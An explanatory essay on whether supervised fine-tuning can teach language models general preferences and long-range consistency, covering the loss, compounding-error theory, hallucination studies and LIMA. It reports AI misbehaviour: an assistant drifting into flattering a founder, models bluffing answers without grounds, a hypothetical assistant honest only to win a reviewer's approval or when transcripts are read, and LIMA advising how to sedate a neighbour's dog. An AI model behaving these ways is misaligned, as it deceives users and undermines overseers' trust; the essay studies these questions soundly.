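# Whether supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model general preferences and long-range consistency

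## What supervised fine-tuning optimises and what the question asks

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect example responses to requests, called demonstrations, and train the model further to give those responses a higher probability. People write some of the demonstrations, and other language models generate many more.

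A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is often useless as an answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Post-training*, give an example from early work with GPT. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Training on demonstrations fixes this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports about 10,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT, an influential OpenAI model from 2022, and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024.

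Few people doubt that SFT teaches the format of an answer, but they disagree about what else it can teach. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on a rival training method, states one common view: "Supervised fine-tuning teaches form." On that view, taste and judgement have to come from other kinds of training. The opposing view is that well-chosen demonstrations can give a model general dispositions that hold in situations the demonstrations never covered. Both views rely on claims about what SFT optimises, and some of the usual claims are wrong.

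### The loss

Suppose a demonstration is three tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 (given the first) and the third 0.9 (given the first two). The next-token loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the three losses are about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and they sum to about 1.02. In general, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

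$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training shifts the parameters, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the total over all the demonstrations. The formula is the same one that developers use in pretraining. The main difference, apart from the data, is that in SFT they usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users type.

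Now multiply the three probabilities instead. The product, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, is the probability that the model would generate exactly this reply, and the negative logarithm of 0.36 is again 1.02. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds at any length:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The summed token losses equal the negative log-probability of the whole response. SFT does calculate the loss "one token at a time", but that phrase is misleading about the target, because training minimises the loss over the entire sequence. Many implementations average over tokens instead of summing. For a single response, this only changes the scale. Across responses of different lengths, dividing each response's sum by its own length gives each token in a short response more weight than each token in a long one.

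SFT minimises log loss, though it is also often said to optimise next-token *accuracy*, which counts how often the model's top choice matches the demonstration. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, distinguish the two because the theory of imitation gives different guarantees for them, and they identify log loss as the one used in language modelling. Suppose a demonstration has 100 tokens, and one model gives every correct token a probability of 0.6 while another gives every correct token 0.99. Both have perfect accuracy. Yet if each model samples tokens according to its own probabilities, the second reproduces the reply about 37 times in 100 and the first essentially never (0.6 to the hundredth power is less than one in a sextillion). The first model cannot improve its accuracy, but its total log loss on the reply is still about 51 nats.

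### Teacher forcing and rollouts

During training, the model never continues from its own predictions. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, describes this procedure, which is called teacher forcing. At each position the model predicts the next token from the correct preceding tokens, then moves on to the next position with the correct token in place, whatever it predicted. In the three-token example, 0.8 is the probability of the second token given the demonstration's first token. The model would have started with a different token half the time, but the calculation doesn't include what it would have written after that.

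The chain rule of probability requires teacher forcing, because the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the reply's own earlier tokens. The loss therefore measures exactly how likely the model is to produce the whole demonstration, which is where defenders of SFT start. Critics start from the fact that it only tests the model's predictions when the preceding tokens come from the demonstration.

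In use, the model draws a token from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. A complete output of this kind is called a rollout. If an early token makes the text unlike any of the training demonstrations, the model bases every later prediction on that unfamiliar text, and critics argue that errors then compound.

Training data is on-policy if the model itself generated it and off-policy otherwise. Lambert notes that the strict sense requires the current version of the model to have produced the data, but much of the literature also accepts text from a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version). SFT data is normally off-policy. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the SFT loss from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The distillation loss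 reduces to the SFT loss when the student gets only the single token the teacher happened to pick at each position, instead of the teacher's full set of probabilities.

The formula, however, does not specify where the responses come from. DeepSeek, for example, sampled responses from a partly trained version of its R1 model, discarded the bad ones, and used SFT on the resulting set of about 800,000. Objecting to off-policy data is therefore different from objecting to the loss, although critics of SFT often raise both objections together.

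### Imitation, comparison and reward

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars from recordings of experts have an older name for SFT, behaviour cloning. They treat each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as the right answer, then fit a model by ordinary supervised learning. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which applies this framework to text, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) is the language model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also describes SFT as behaviour cloning on expert demonstrations.

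Writing an essay is an unusually simple case because the state changes only when the model adds a token, whereas a robot's surroundings can change unpredictably. Once a user replies or a software tool returns a result, that input changes the state too. The number of steps in an output or task is its horizon. This term is also ambiguous when applied to language models, because a step can be a token, a conversational turn or an action in the world.

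Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores instead of demonstrations. The model generates its own rollouts, a reward function scores each one, and training raises the expected reward, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. The reward may come from a program, such as a unit test for code, or from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Developers don't need to write a good answer in advance, as long as the model sometimes produces one.

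Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of two answers to a question about what malaria is. One is a definition quoted from the US Centers for Disease Control, and the other is a claim not to know. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most widely used version, raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

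Lambert contrasts SFT, which makes "a per-token update", with RL from human feedback, which tunes at the level of the response. Given the chain rule of probability, that contrast is weaker than it sounds. His stronger point is that comparisons and rewards teach the model which responses to avoid. SFT also lowers the probability of everything outside the demonstration, because probabilities must sum to 1, but it does so regardless of quality. The gradient pushes each alternative token down in proportion to its current probability, so a good synonym can lose more probability than a harmful answer.

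### Two questions in one

People who ask whether SFT can teach "real" values or "real" coherence are usually asking two questions at once. The first is whether a model trained on demonstrations that favour one kind of outcome in some situations will choose the same way in new kinds of situations. The second is whether the model's behaviour at the end of a long output or conversation is still consistent with its behaviour at the start.

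A model can have general preferences without long-range consistency, or the reverse. One model might refuse to assist with fraud in every setting a tester can devise, yet give way on the fortieth turn of a conversation. Another might keep up a character for a hundred pages, then drop it when a prompt arrives in an unfamiliar format. The remedies might differ too. It would be natural to try longer demonstrations for the first model and more varied ones for the second. Long demonstrations do not remove teacher forcing, though. Some developers compute the loss on every assistant turn of a long conversation and others only on the last, but in both cases the earlier turns in the model's input come from the demonstrator.

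### What would count as a preference

The word "preference" has two uses in this field. In preference optimisation, it refers to the preferences of whoever labelled the pairs of responses. A model's preference is a disposition, shown in its choices, to favour one kind of outcome over another across many situations. This definition doesn't assume that the model has feelings, but it does require more than a habit of wording.

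Jurafsky and Martin describe how Bianchi and colleagues built data in 2024 to train models to decline harmful requests. They had a language model paraphrase harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money ("Give me a list of ways to embezzle money"), and paired them with replies that refuse and explain that embezzlement is a serious crime. Adding as few as 500 of these examples to a much larger instruction set made models substantially less harmful.

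That is a useful result, and it leaves open what the models learned. A refusal of one more paraphrase could come from nothing deeper than an association between the word "embezzle" and the phrase "I can't fulfill that request". Harder cases would separate the possibilities:

- A user asks for a spreadsheet that shaves small sums off client accounts without the change appearing on monthly statements. The telltale word is missing, but the outcome is the same.
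- The model is running a company's payments, and a manager tells it to pay invoices from a supplier that does not exist. Here the choice is an action, with no question to refuse.
- An auditor asks how embezzlers usually hide their thefts, in order to catch one. A habit tied to the word would produce a refusal. A preference against theft would not.

A model that chose sensibly in all three kinds of situation would be hard to describe without the word "preference", while one that did so only in the first would have something narrower. There is no agreed threshold for how many kinds of situation are enough, so having a preference is a matter of degree.

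Fine-tuning can teach a model a habit of wording even in a task with no moral content. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with prompts that always named the moves up, down, left and right. They then tested the models with instructions that used the digits 1 to 4 for the moves. As training went on, success under the new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed to near zero. When the experimenters kept these instructions but scored the answers by the old vocabulary, success was close to its level on the original task, so the models were still solving the puzzles but ignoring the instructions about how to answer. When the training prompts instead assigned random words to the moves, with a new set for each example, the same loss produced models that did markedly better on unseen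 instructions.

This is why a test of SFT needs new types of task, not just new examples of a type used in training. Tasks within a collection overlap heavily. Jurafsky and Martin point out that one popular set of 1,600 tasks includes 25 datasets for a single skill, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Withholding one of the 25 would prove little, so evaluators group similar tasks into clusters and withhold a whole cluster at a time. In the embezzlement example, this would mean training on refusals to help with theft from employers and testing on, say, insurance fraud or rigged tenders.

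### Why deployed models do not settle it

Many of the assistants people use every day follow consistent policies over long tasks, but their behaviour doesn't show whether SFT can teach this. The models of 2026 are trained with SFT and a great deal of RL, in recipes that differ between developers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, each trained with SFT and then RL. The developers combine the experts by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model generates its own rollouts and learns to match the experts' probabilities on them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) starts with general SFT and adds RL and distillation from several teachers. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), RL produces the largest model's experts, their weights are merged, and a round of targeted SFT refines the result. If one of these models stays consistent across a long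 task, any of the stages could be responsible.

Checkpoints from between the stages are more informative. Lambert asks the same question of a Tülu 3 model after SFT and again after DPO. The two answers have similar content, but the later one is longer and adds headings and lists. One prompt is only anecdotal evidence, but the method is sound, and most experiments that bear on SFT use some form of it, training copies of one base model differently and comparing them.

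A model with no training beyond SFT may still have been shaped by RL through its data. The R1 demonstrations came from a model that had already been through RL, and much of Tülu 3's instruction data came from finished assistants such as GPT-4o. When a model learns a consistent disposition from text like that, it shows that SFT can transfer the disposition. It is harder to test whether SFT on human writing alone could have produced it.

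## The case that copying fixed examples is not enough

Critics of SFT often say that imitation is shallow. This complaint combines five separate arguments, which need different remedies because some concern the loss, some concern fixed data, and one applies to any method that learns from a finite number of examples.

### Errors in unfamiliar states

The oldest argument comes from robotics. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. Ordinary supervised learning instead assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Mistakes can therefore compound, and the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

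Suppose a learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it stays in the kind of state that the expert visits. Assume the worst about what happens next: one mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and it gets every later step wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, add up the cost as follows. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, because the learner has to get $t-1$ steps right and then slip. It loses that step and all the remaining ones, $T-t+1$ in total. The expected number of lost steps is

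$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with $T^2$. The general theorem covers any task in which a step costs between 0 and 1, and it puts the extra cost at no more than $\varepsilon T^2$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the sum is about 5 lost steps in a 100-step task and about 368 in a 1,000-step task, so a task ten times as long loses about 75 times as many steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the losses would be 0.1 steps and 1 step.

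The bound reflects a way that errors can actually accumulate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the previous correct item, which is called teacher forcing. When the model must use its own predictions instead, an error rate of 0.001 leads to about 284 expected mistakes in 1,000 predictions.

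Critics apply the same reasoning to language models. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT treats every earlier step as correct, so a model never learns to recover from its own failures. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026) raise the same concern about very long inputs and outputs, where distracting passages and other difficulties can add to the drift. Yann LeCun makes a related argument that the chance of a fully correct output shrinks exponentially with length.

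The worry applies to consistency of character as well as to accuracy. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on conversations in which an assistant criticizes business plans frankly. On the twelfth turn, a founder pushes back and the model praises a bad idea. Its input now contains an assistant that flatters, which none of the demonstrations did, and a model trained to continue text may well keep flattering. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a similar tendency in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he said that one reason chatbots make false statements is that they continue an earlier mistake.

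How much of this carries over depends on whether a mistake is irreversible. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a learner errs at rate $\varepsilon$ in the states that it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert could repair any mistake in five steps, a task of 1,000 steps would lose about 5 of them instead of 368. Ordinary prose is probably close to this case, since a writer can usually carry on from a clumsy sentence. A wrong line early in a proof is harder to recover from. But SFT measures the error rate only in the demonstrator's states, so a low training loss doesn't establish that the model could make the repair.

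Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations, lets it act, and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. The expert then records what they would have done in each state. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains the next policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds, the expert can also choose some of the actions, because a poor policy would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one will never reach. For an essay, the expert would continue a draft that the model had begun, leaving its flaws in place.

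Each round of DAgger is ordinary supervised learning with the usual loss, and only the states in the dataset change. The argument about compounding errors is therefore an objection to fixed demonstrations. Researchers have since tried the same approach on language-model agents.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, even a learner that can query the expert during training cannot avoid quadratic growth. Some states never come up in training, and the learner has no information about what to do in them. In the worst case, DAgger is no better than plain behaviour cloning. They also found that behaviour cloning makes no errors after a single demonstration on the task Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth. That example shows how much a given error rate could hurt performance, but not how large the error rate will be after training. Foster and colleagues argue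 that training with log loss can avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions, chiefly that the model can represent the expert exactly.

### One decisive token

A second argument is about how SFT weights the parts of a demonstration. Suppose a user asks whether to sign a lease with a ruinous clause. The 200-token demonstration opens with "No" and then politely explains the clause.

If the model gives "No" and "Yes" a probability of 0.5 each, it will give terrible advice half the time. The loss on that token is 0.69, which adds only about 0.0035 to the mean loss for the 200-token reply. Raising the probability of each of the other 199 tokens from 0.900 to 0.903 would lower the mean loss by about as much as getting the advice right every time. Two checkpoints could therefore have the same mean loss to two decimal places but differ in how often they give the right advice.

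The explanation that follows helps less than one might expect, because under teacher forcing the demonstration's "No" is already in the input when the model predicts the reasons against signing. The model can predict those reasons fairly well without judging the lease, simply because they follow a "No". More of the demonstration's tokens would depend on judgement if it worked through the clause before giving its verdict.

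Shen and colleagues call the general problem gradient starvation. They argue that common, easy tokens use up most of the training signal before the model has learned the rare ones that decide whether an answer is right. They present this as a position and support it with other people's experiments. But a token's pull on the model's output scores is proportional to one minus its probability, so a decisive token at 0.5 pulls five times as hard as a routine token at 0.9. Easy tokens can therefore dominate only by outnumbering the decisive ones. In the lease example, the 199 routine tokens have about 40 times the combined pull of the "No", though they pull in many different directions.

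Mean loss is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has learned a stance, but that doesn't mean training will fail to teach one. If hundreds of demonstrations advise against bad contracts, the gradients from the tokens that determine the advice add up, while much of the gradient from incidental wording cancels out. The loss is also still lowest when the model gives the right advice every time.

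This objection does concern the loss, and Shen and colleagues favour changing it by multiplying each token's term by a weight. A large weight strengthens the signal from a critical token, a weight of zero removes the signal from a trivial one, and a negative weight trains the model away from an error. Somebody still has to decide which tokens are critical, which is easy for a "No" at the start of a reply but much harder when a model conveys its stance through emphasis and omission.

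### No contrast, and a ceiling set by the data

SFT shows a model what to say but gives it no examples of worse answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) uses learning theory to argue that a careless or hostile demonstrator can therefore teach a learner the wrong rule by omitting the examples that would expose the error. If the learner can propose its own answers and be told when they are wrong, as in RL, a teacher who answers truthfully can't hide the error for long. Goldberg found the more familiar objection, that SFT penalises good paraphrases, less convincing because supervised training seemed to work well in practice despite this.

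Because the supervised loss does not contrast good responses with bad ones, the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the model can learn to behave. Suppose three in ten demonstrations flatter the user. The log loss is lowest when the model flatters at the same rate, whereas training with a reward that scored flattery lower would push the rate towards zero. A developer could instead remove the flattering demonstrations, which would raise the limit, but the loss would still not contrast good responses with bad ones.

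By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, drawn mostly from conversations and answers already available online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation models' replies as good as ChatGPT's or better.

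The same training made the models worse at answering factual questions. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a standard set of such questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | Before imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | ChatGPT data aimed at factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment with about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the test. Imitation worked when the examples covered the skill being tested.

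The broadly trained models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between two samples from ChatGPT. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model's answer about a reinforcement learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong.

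These results are now mostly of historical interest as evidence about whether imitation works. The base models were weak by later standards, and Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data. Ramos and colleagues have since fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers that a much larger model wrote about long documents. SFT alone improved its handling of long inputs and preserved its ability on short ones. The earlier results remain more useful as a warning that casual raters can mistake a confident manner for competence.

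The 2023 study also contains a result that favours SFT. As the amount of imitation data grew, the models' outputs became less toxic, because the models had learned to refuse requests the way ChatGPT does. They picked up some of ChatGPT's conduct from the broad data, though not its factual knowledge. The toxicity test doesn't show whether that conduct was a preference or a habit of wording.

### Answers the model has no basis for

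Schulman also gave a reason in his talk to think that imitating a better-informed demonstrator does harm. On his account, a model stores facts during pretraining, and a modest amount of fine-tuning teaches it how to use them. If a training example includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, and the model already has the answer, "sci-fi", it learns to report what it knows. If the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off, and the model has never come across *Solo*, training still raises the probability of that answer. The answer is correct, but the model learns to answer confidently without any basis. The person writing the demonstration can't tell which case applies. Goldberg adds the reverse case, in which a model that knows a fact learns to say "I don't know" from a demonstrator who doesn't know it.

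Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, made a more general version of the argument two years earlier. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg of a drug to half of the patients and 10 mg to the other half, based on their weight. A model that can't see the weights fits these demonstrations best by choosing 5 or 10 mg at random and stating the dose as confidently as the doctor did. More generally, a model best imitates someone who has information it lacks by presenting guesses as knowledge. Gao was particularly concerned that nothing alerts the developer when this happens.

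Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture in a controlled experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They drew 170 answers to each of a large set of factual questions from Google's PaLM 2 model and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as they learned them, their accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. One copy trained only on unknown facts still answered 96% of the easiest test questions correctly when the experimenters stopped training early, but only 56% after 50 passes through the data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that hallucinations appeared as soon as a model began to acquire new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced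 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that even a little new material had a marked effect when every fact of a given type was new.

The harm is well established, but Schulman's explanation for it is less secure. If SFT teaches a general habit of answering without grounds, it shouldn't matter what the new facts are about. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts and varied only the names. Made-up places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", caused models to forget facts about real places. Names made of random characters caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This suggests that new facts overwrite old ones stored in a similar form. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the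 model still learned nearly all the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly. Schulman also worries that a model will bluff instead of admitting ignorance on questions it could never answer, which their test doesn't measure. But a reader of Goldberg's post objected early on, pointing out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models made things up less often than either the base models or the models given further RL. Another reader replied that the advantage over RL held only for the largest model.

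Gekhman and colleagues estimated what a model knows by sampling its answers, and removing the unknown facts from the training data greatly reduced the damage from fine-tuning. Much of the problem therefore lies in writing demonstrations without checking them against what the model knows. Goldberg's conclusion that truthful answering requires RL, because nobody knows what a model knows, is too strong. Schulman himself took the more moderate position that SFT can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but RL is needed to teach it when to do so.

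### Many motives fit the same examples

The last argument applies even if the demonstrations and the loss are perfect. Imagine a large set of conversations in which a shop's assistant tells customers the truth about faults in its products. The assistant might value honesty, or it might be following a company policy that requires candour, trying to avoid complaints, or seeking the approval of whoever reads the transcripts. As long as all these motives lead to the same replies, it is impossible to tell from the demonstrations which one is at work. The motives would lead to different replies if the company decided to conceal a fault, or if nobody were reading the transcripts.

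Two models that give the same probabilities to every token of every demonstration have the same loss, however differently they behave outside the demonstrations. Reweighting the tokens doesn't change this, and neither does using many examples if they are all alike. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a situation, such as whether a manager is present and whether money is at stake, and a rule specifies whether to disclose a fault for each of the 1,024 combinations. If the demonstrations cover only 100 combinations, they don't show what to do in the other 924, so $2^{924}$ different rules fit the data perfectly.

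Nearly all of the rules that fit the demonstrations are absurd, and a pretrained model already favors some over others. Which rule it learns depends on something besides the demonstrations, such as what the model absorbed in pretraining or which solutions the training procedure reaches most easily. Researchers can study these leanings by experiment, but they can't determine them by inspecting the dataset. This does not mean that the model will end up with a bad motive.

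RL has the same gap. It gives the model feedback on its own attempts, which is the advantage Goldberg describes, but only in situations that come up in training. An honest reviewer would give full marks both to a model that cares about honesty and to one that cares about the reviewer's approval. The useful evidence comes from situations where these motives conflict. A demonstration in which the assistant is honest even though the reviewer will disapprove can rule out approval-seeking as the motive, while examples without that conflict cannot.

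## The case that copying good examples can be enough

Most defenders of SFT claim only that copying works for some models and some data. One of their arguments, from the theory of imitation, is that if a model can match its demonstrator, training on log loss controls the quality of whole outputs, however long they are. The other is that a pretrained model can already produce many kinds of behaviour, good and bad, so the demonstrations only have to pick out the right kind, and a small set may be enough.

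### Matching whole sequences

The summed token loss covers the whole response, so SFT fits a probability distribution over complete sequences. Foster and colleagues build their analysis on this. They measure the difference between the learner's distribution and the expert's with the squared Hellinger distance, which is the squared difference between the square roots of a sequence's two probabilities, summed over every possible sequence. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common.

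Suppose the learner chooses from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the expert's policy is one of them, and the learner fits $n$ demonstrations by log loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance satisfies

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. The length of the demonstrations does not appear, because each one counts as a single observation of a whole sequence.

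To get from distance to quality, give every complete output a score between 0 and $R$. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most $4RD^2$. Foster and colleagues state the combined result as

$$\text{shortfall} \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of the maximum score, whether the reply has 100 tokens or 10,000.

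This is compatible with the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell derived, because they took the error rate per step as given, while Foster and colleagues work with the probability $p$ that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the output. Even if a single departure ruins the whole output, the expected loss is at most $pR$, and training with log loss reduces $p$ at a rate that doesn't depend on length. Teacher forcing tests the model only on the expert's text, but if the expert is deterministic, $p$ is the same on the learner's own text, because the two produce identical text until the first departure.

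The guarantee has three conditions. First, the expert must be among the candidates (realisability). If no parameter setting reproduces the expert, the bound can depend on length again. Second, the model must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with length. Third, $R$ must stay fixed as outputs get longer, as it does when a grader gives an essay one mark. If the learner can earn a point at every step, $R$ equals the number of steps and the total shortfall grows in proportion to length, which is still much slower than growth with the square of length.

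The bound is weaker for human writers because they are not deterministic. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. If $R$ is fixed, the bound still doesn't depend on length, but if every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Querying the expert during training does not help in the worst case, but it can help a great deal in particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct one such task with only two steps. The expert's first move is too complex to copy from a few examples, but a learner that can ask the expert how to correct its first move can easily do so at the second step.

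A bigger obstacle to applying the bound is the number of candidates. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has so many possible settings that $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, and no dataset has close to that many demonstrations. The theorem therefore explains why length need not matter, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of any real language model.

The experiments test the theory more directly than they test language models. Foster and colleagues trained a new network on recordings of an expert network with the same architecture, which guarantees that the learner can represent the expert's policy (realisability). They also rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more. They varied the length of runs from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. The performance gap between learner and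 expert did not grow in either, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. In a simple driving game, it grew a little.

They describe their results on language generation as "more nuanced". The learner had to complete strings of three types of brackets, closing each in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, it fell further behind the expert as the strings got longer. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and so a larger set of candidates. The size of the expert network's weights did increase with length, which is consistent with their explanation. But if they are right, the theorem is less reassuring for language models, because longer writing tasks are usually also harder.

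### The reward implied by a fine-tuned model

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that SFT is a special case of one such method, inverse soft Q-learning. If so, a fine-tuned model contains a reward for every token as well as a way of writing.

The proof is short. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the raw score that the model gives to token $a$ after text $s$, and let $V(s) = \log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$. The model's log-probability for the token is then $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Now read $Q$ as the long-run value of choosing a token and $V$ as the value of a position. The reward for a token is the value of choosing it minus the value of the position it leads to. Inverse soft Q-learning looks for the $Q$ that maximises the total reward of the expert's text, minus the value of the starting position:

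$$\sum_t \bigl[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\bigr] - V(s_0) \;=\; \sum_t \bigl[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\bigr] \;=\; \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The two sides subtract the same position values, except for the value of the finished text, which is zero. The right-hand side is the negative of the SFT loss. The equivalence holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones and there is no extra penalty on the choice of reward.

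The algebra can't establish that SFT gives a model preferences, because it works for any model that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, including one trained on random text. The reward isn't unique either. Each step's reward can be increased by the change in any function of the text so far, and the best behaviour stays the same because these additions cancel over the whole response. One valid reward is the model's own log-probability, which just restates how the model writes. A reward for tokens in context also need not track outcomes. It could favour admitting a fault to a customer and hiding the same fault from an auditor.

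Li and colleagues' experiments with the reward are more informative. They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations and scored each token by how much its log-probability had risen since a checkpoint halfway through training. One test used a problem about a worker who earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. When the experimenters changed a correct solution to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the score fell at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens. They then trained the models further with RL, using these scores as the reward, with the same prompts and no new demonstrations. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting models' responses to those of the original SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and test set.

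So the SFT models had learned more about good answers than their own replies showed. That counts against the view that SFT teaches only form. But the replies improved only after RL on the models' own rollouts, which is what critics of pure SFT would recommend.

### A thousand examples

The argument from pretraining became prominent when Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with people. To test it, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, without RL. They selected 750 from online forums and how-to guides, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

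Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading assistants at the time on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL, 65%. Raters can favor replies that sound confident, as Gudibande and colleagues showed in the same month. All of these models are also long out of date.

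Some of the smaller tests bear more directly on preferences and consistency:

- On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, Zhou and colleagues rated 45% of the replies excellent and 20% failures. On a sample of ordinary test prompts, the figures were 50% and 12%.
- In ten live conversations, the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After they retrained it with just 30 multi-turn dialogues added, it failed on 1 of 46. The conversations averaged fewer than five turns, so this is evidence about short-range consistency at best.
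- Only 13 of the demonstrations dealt with harmful or toxic requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

The dog example looks like the narrow kind of learning that critics describe. The model refused some openly harmful requests but missed one where the harm was implicit.

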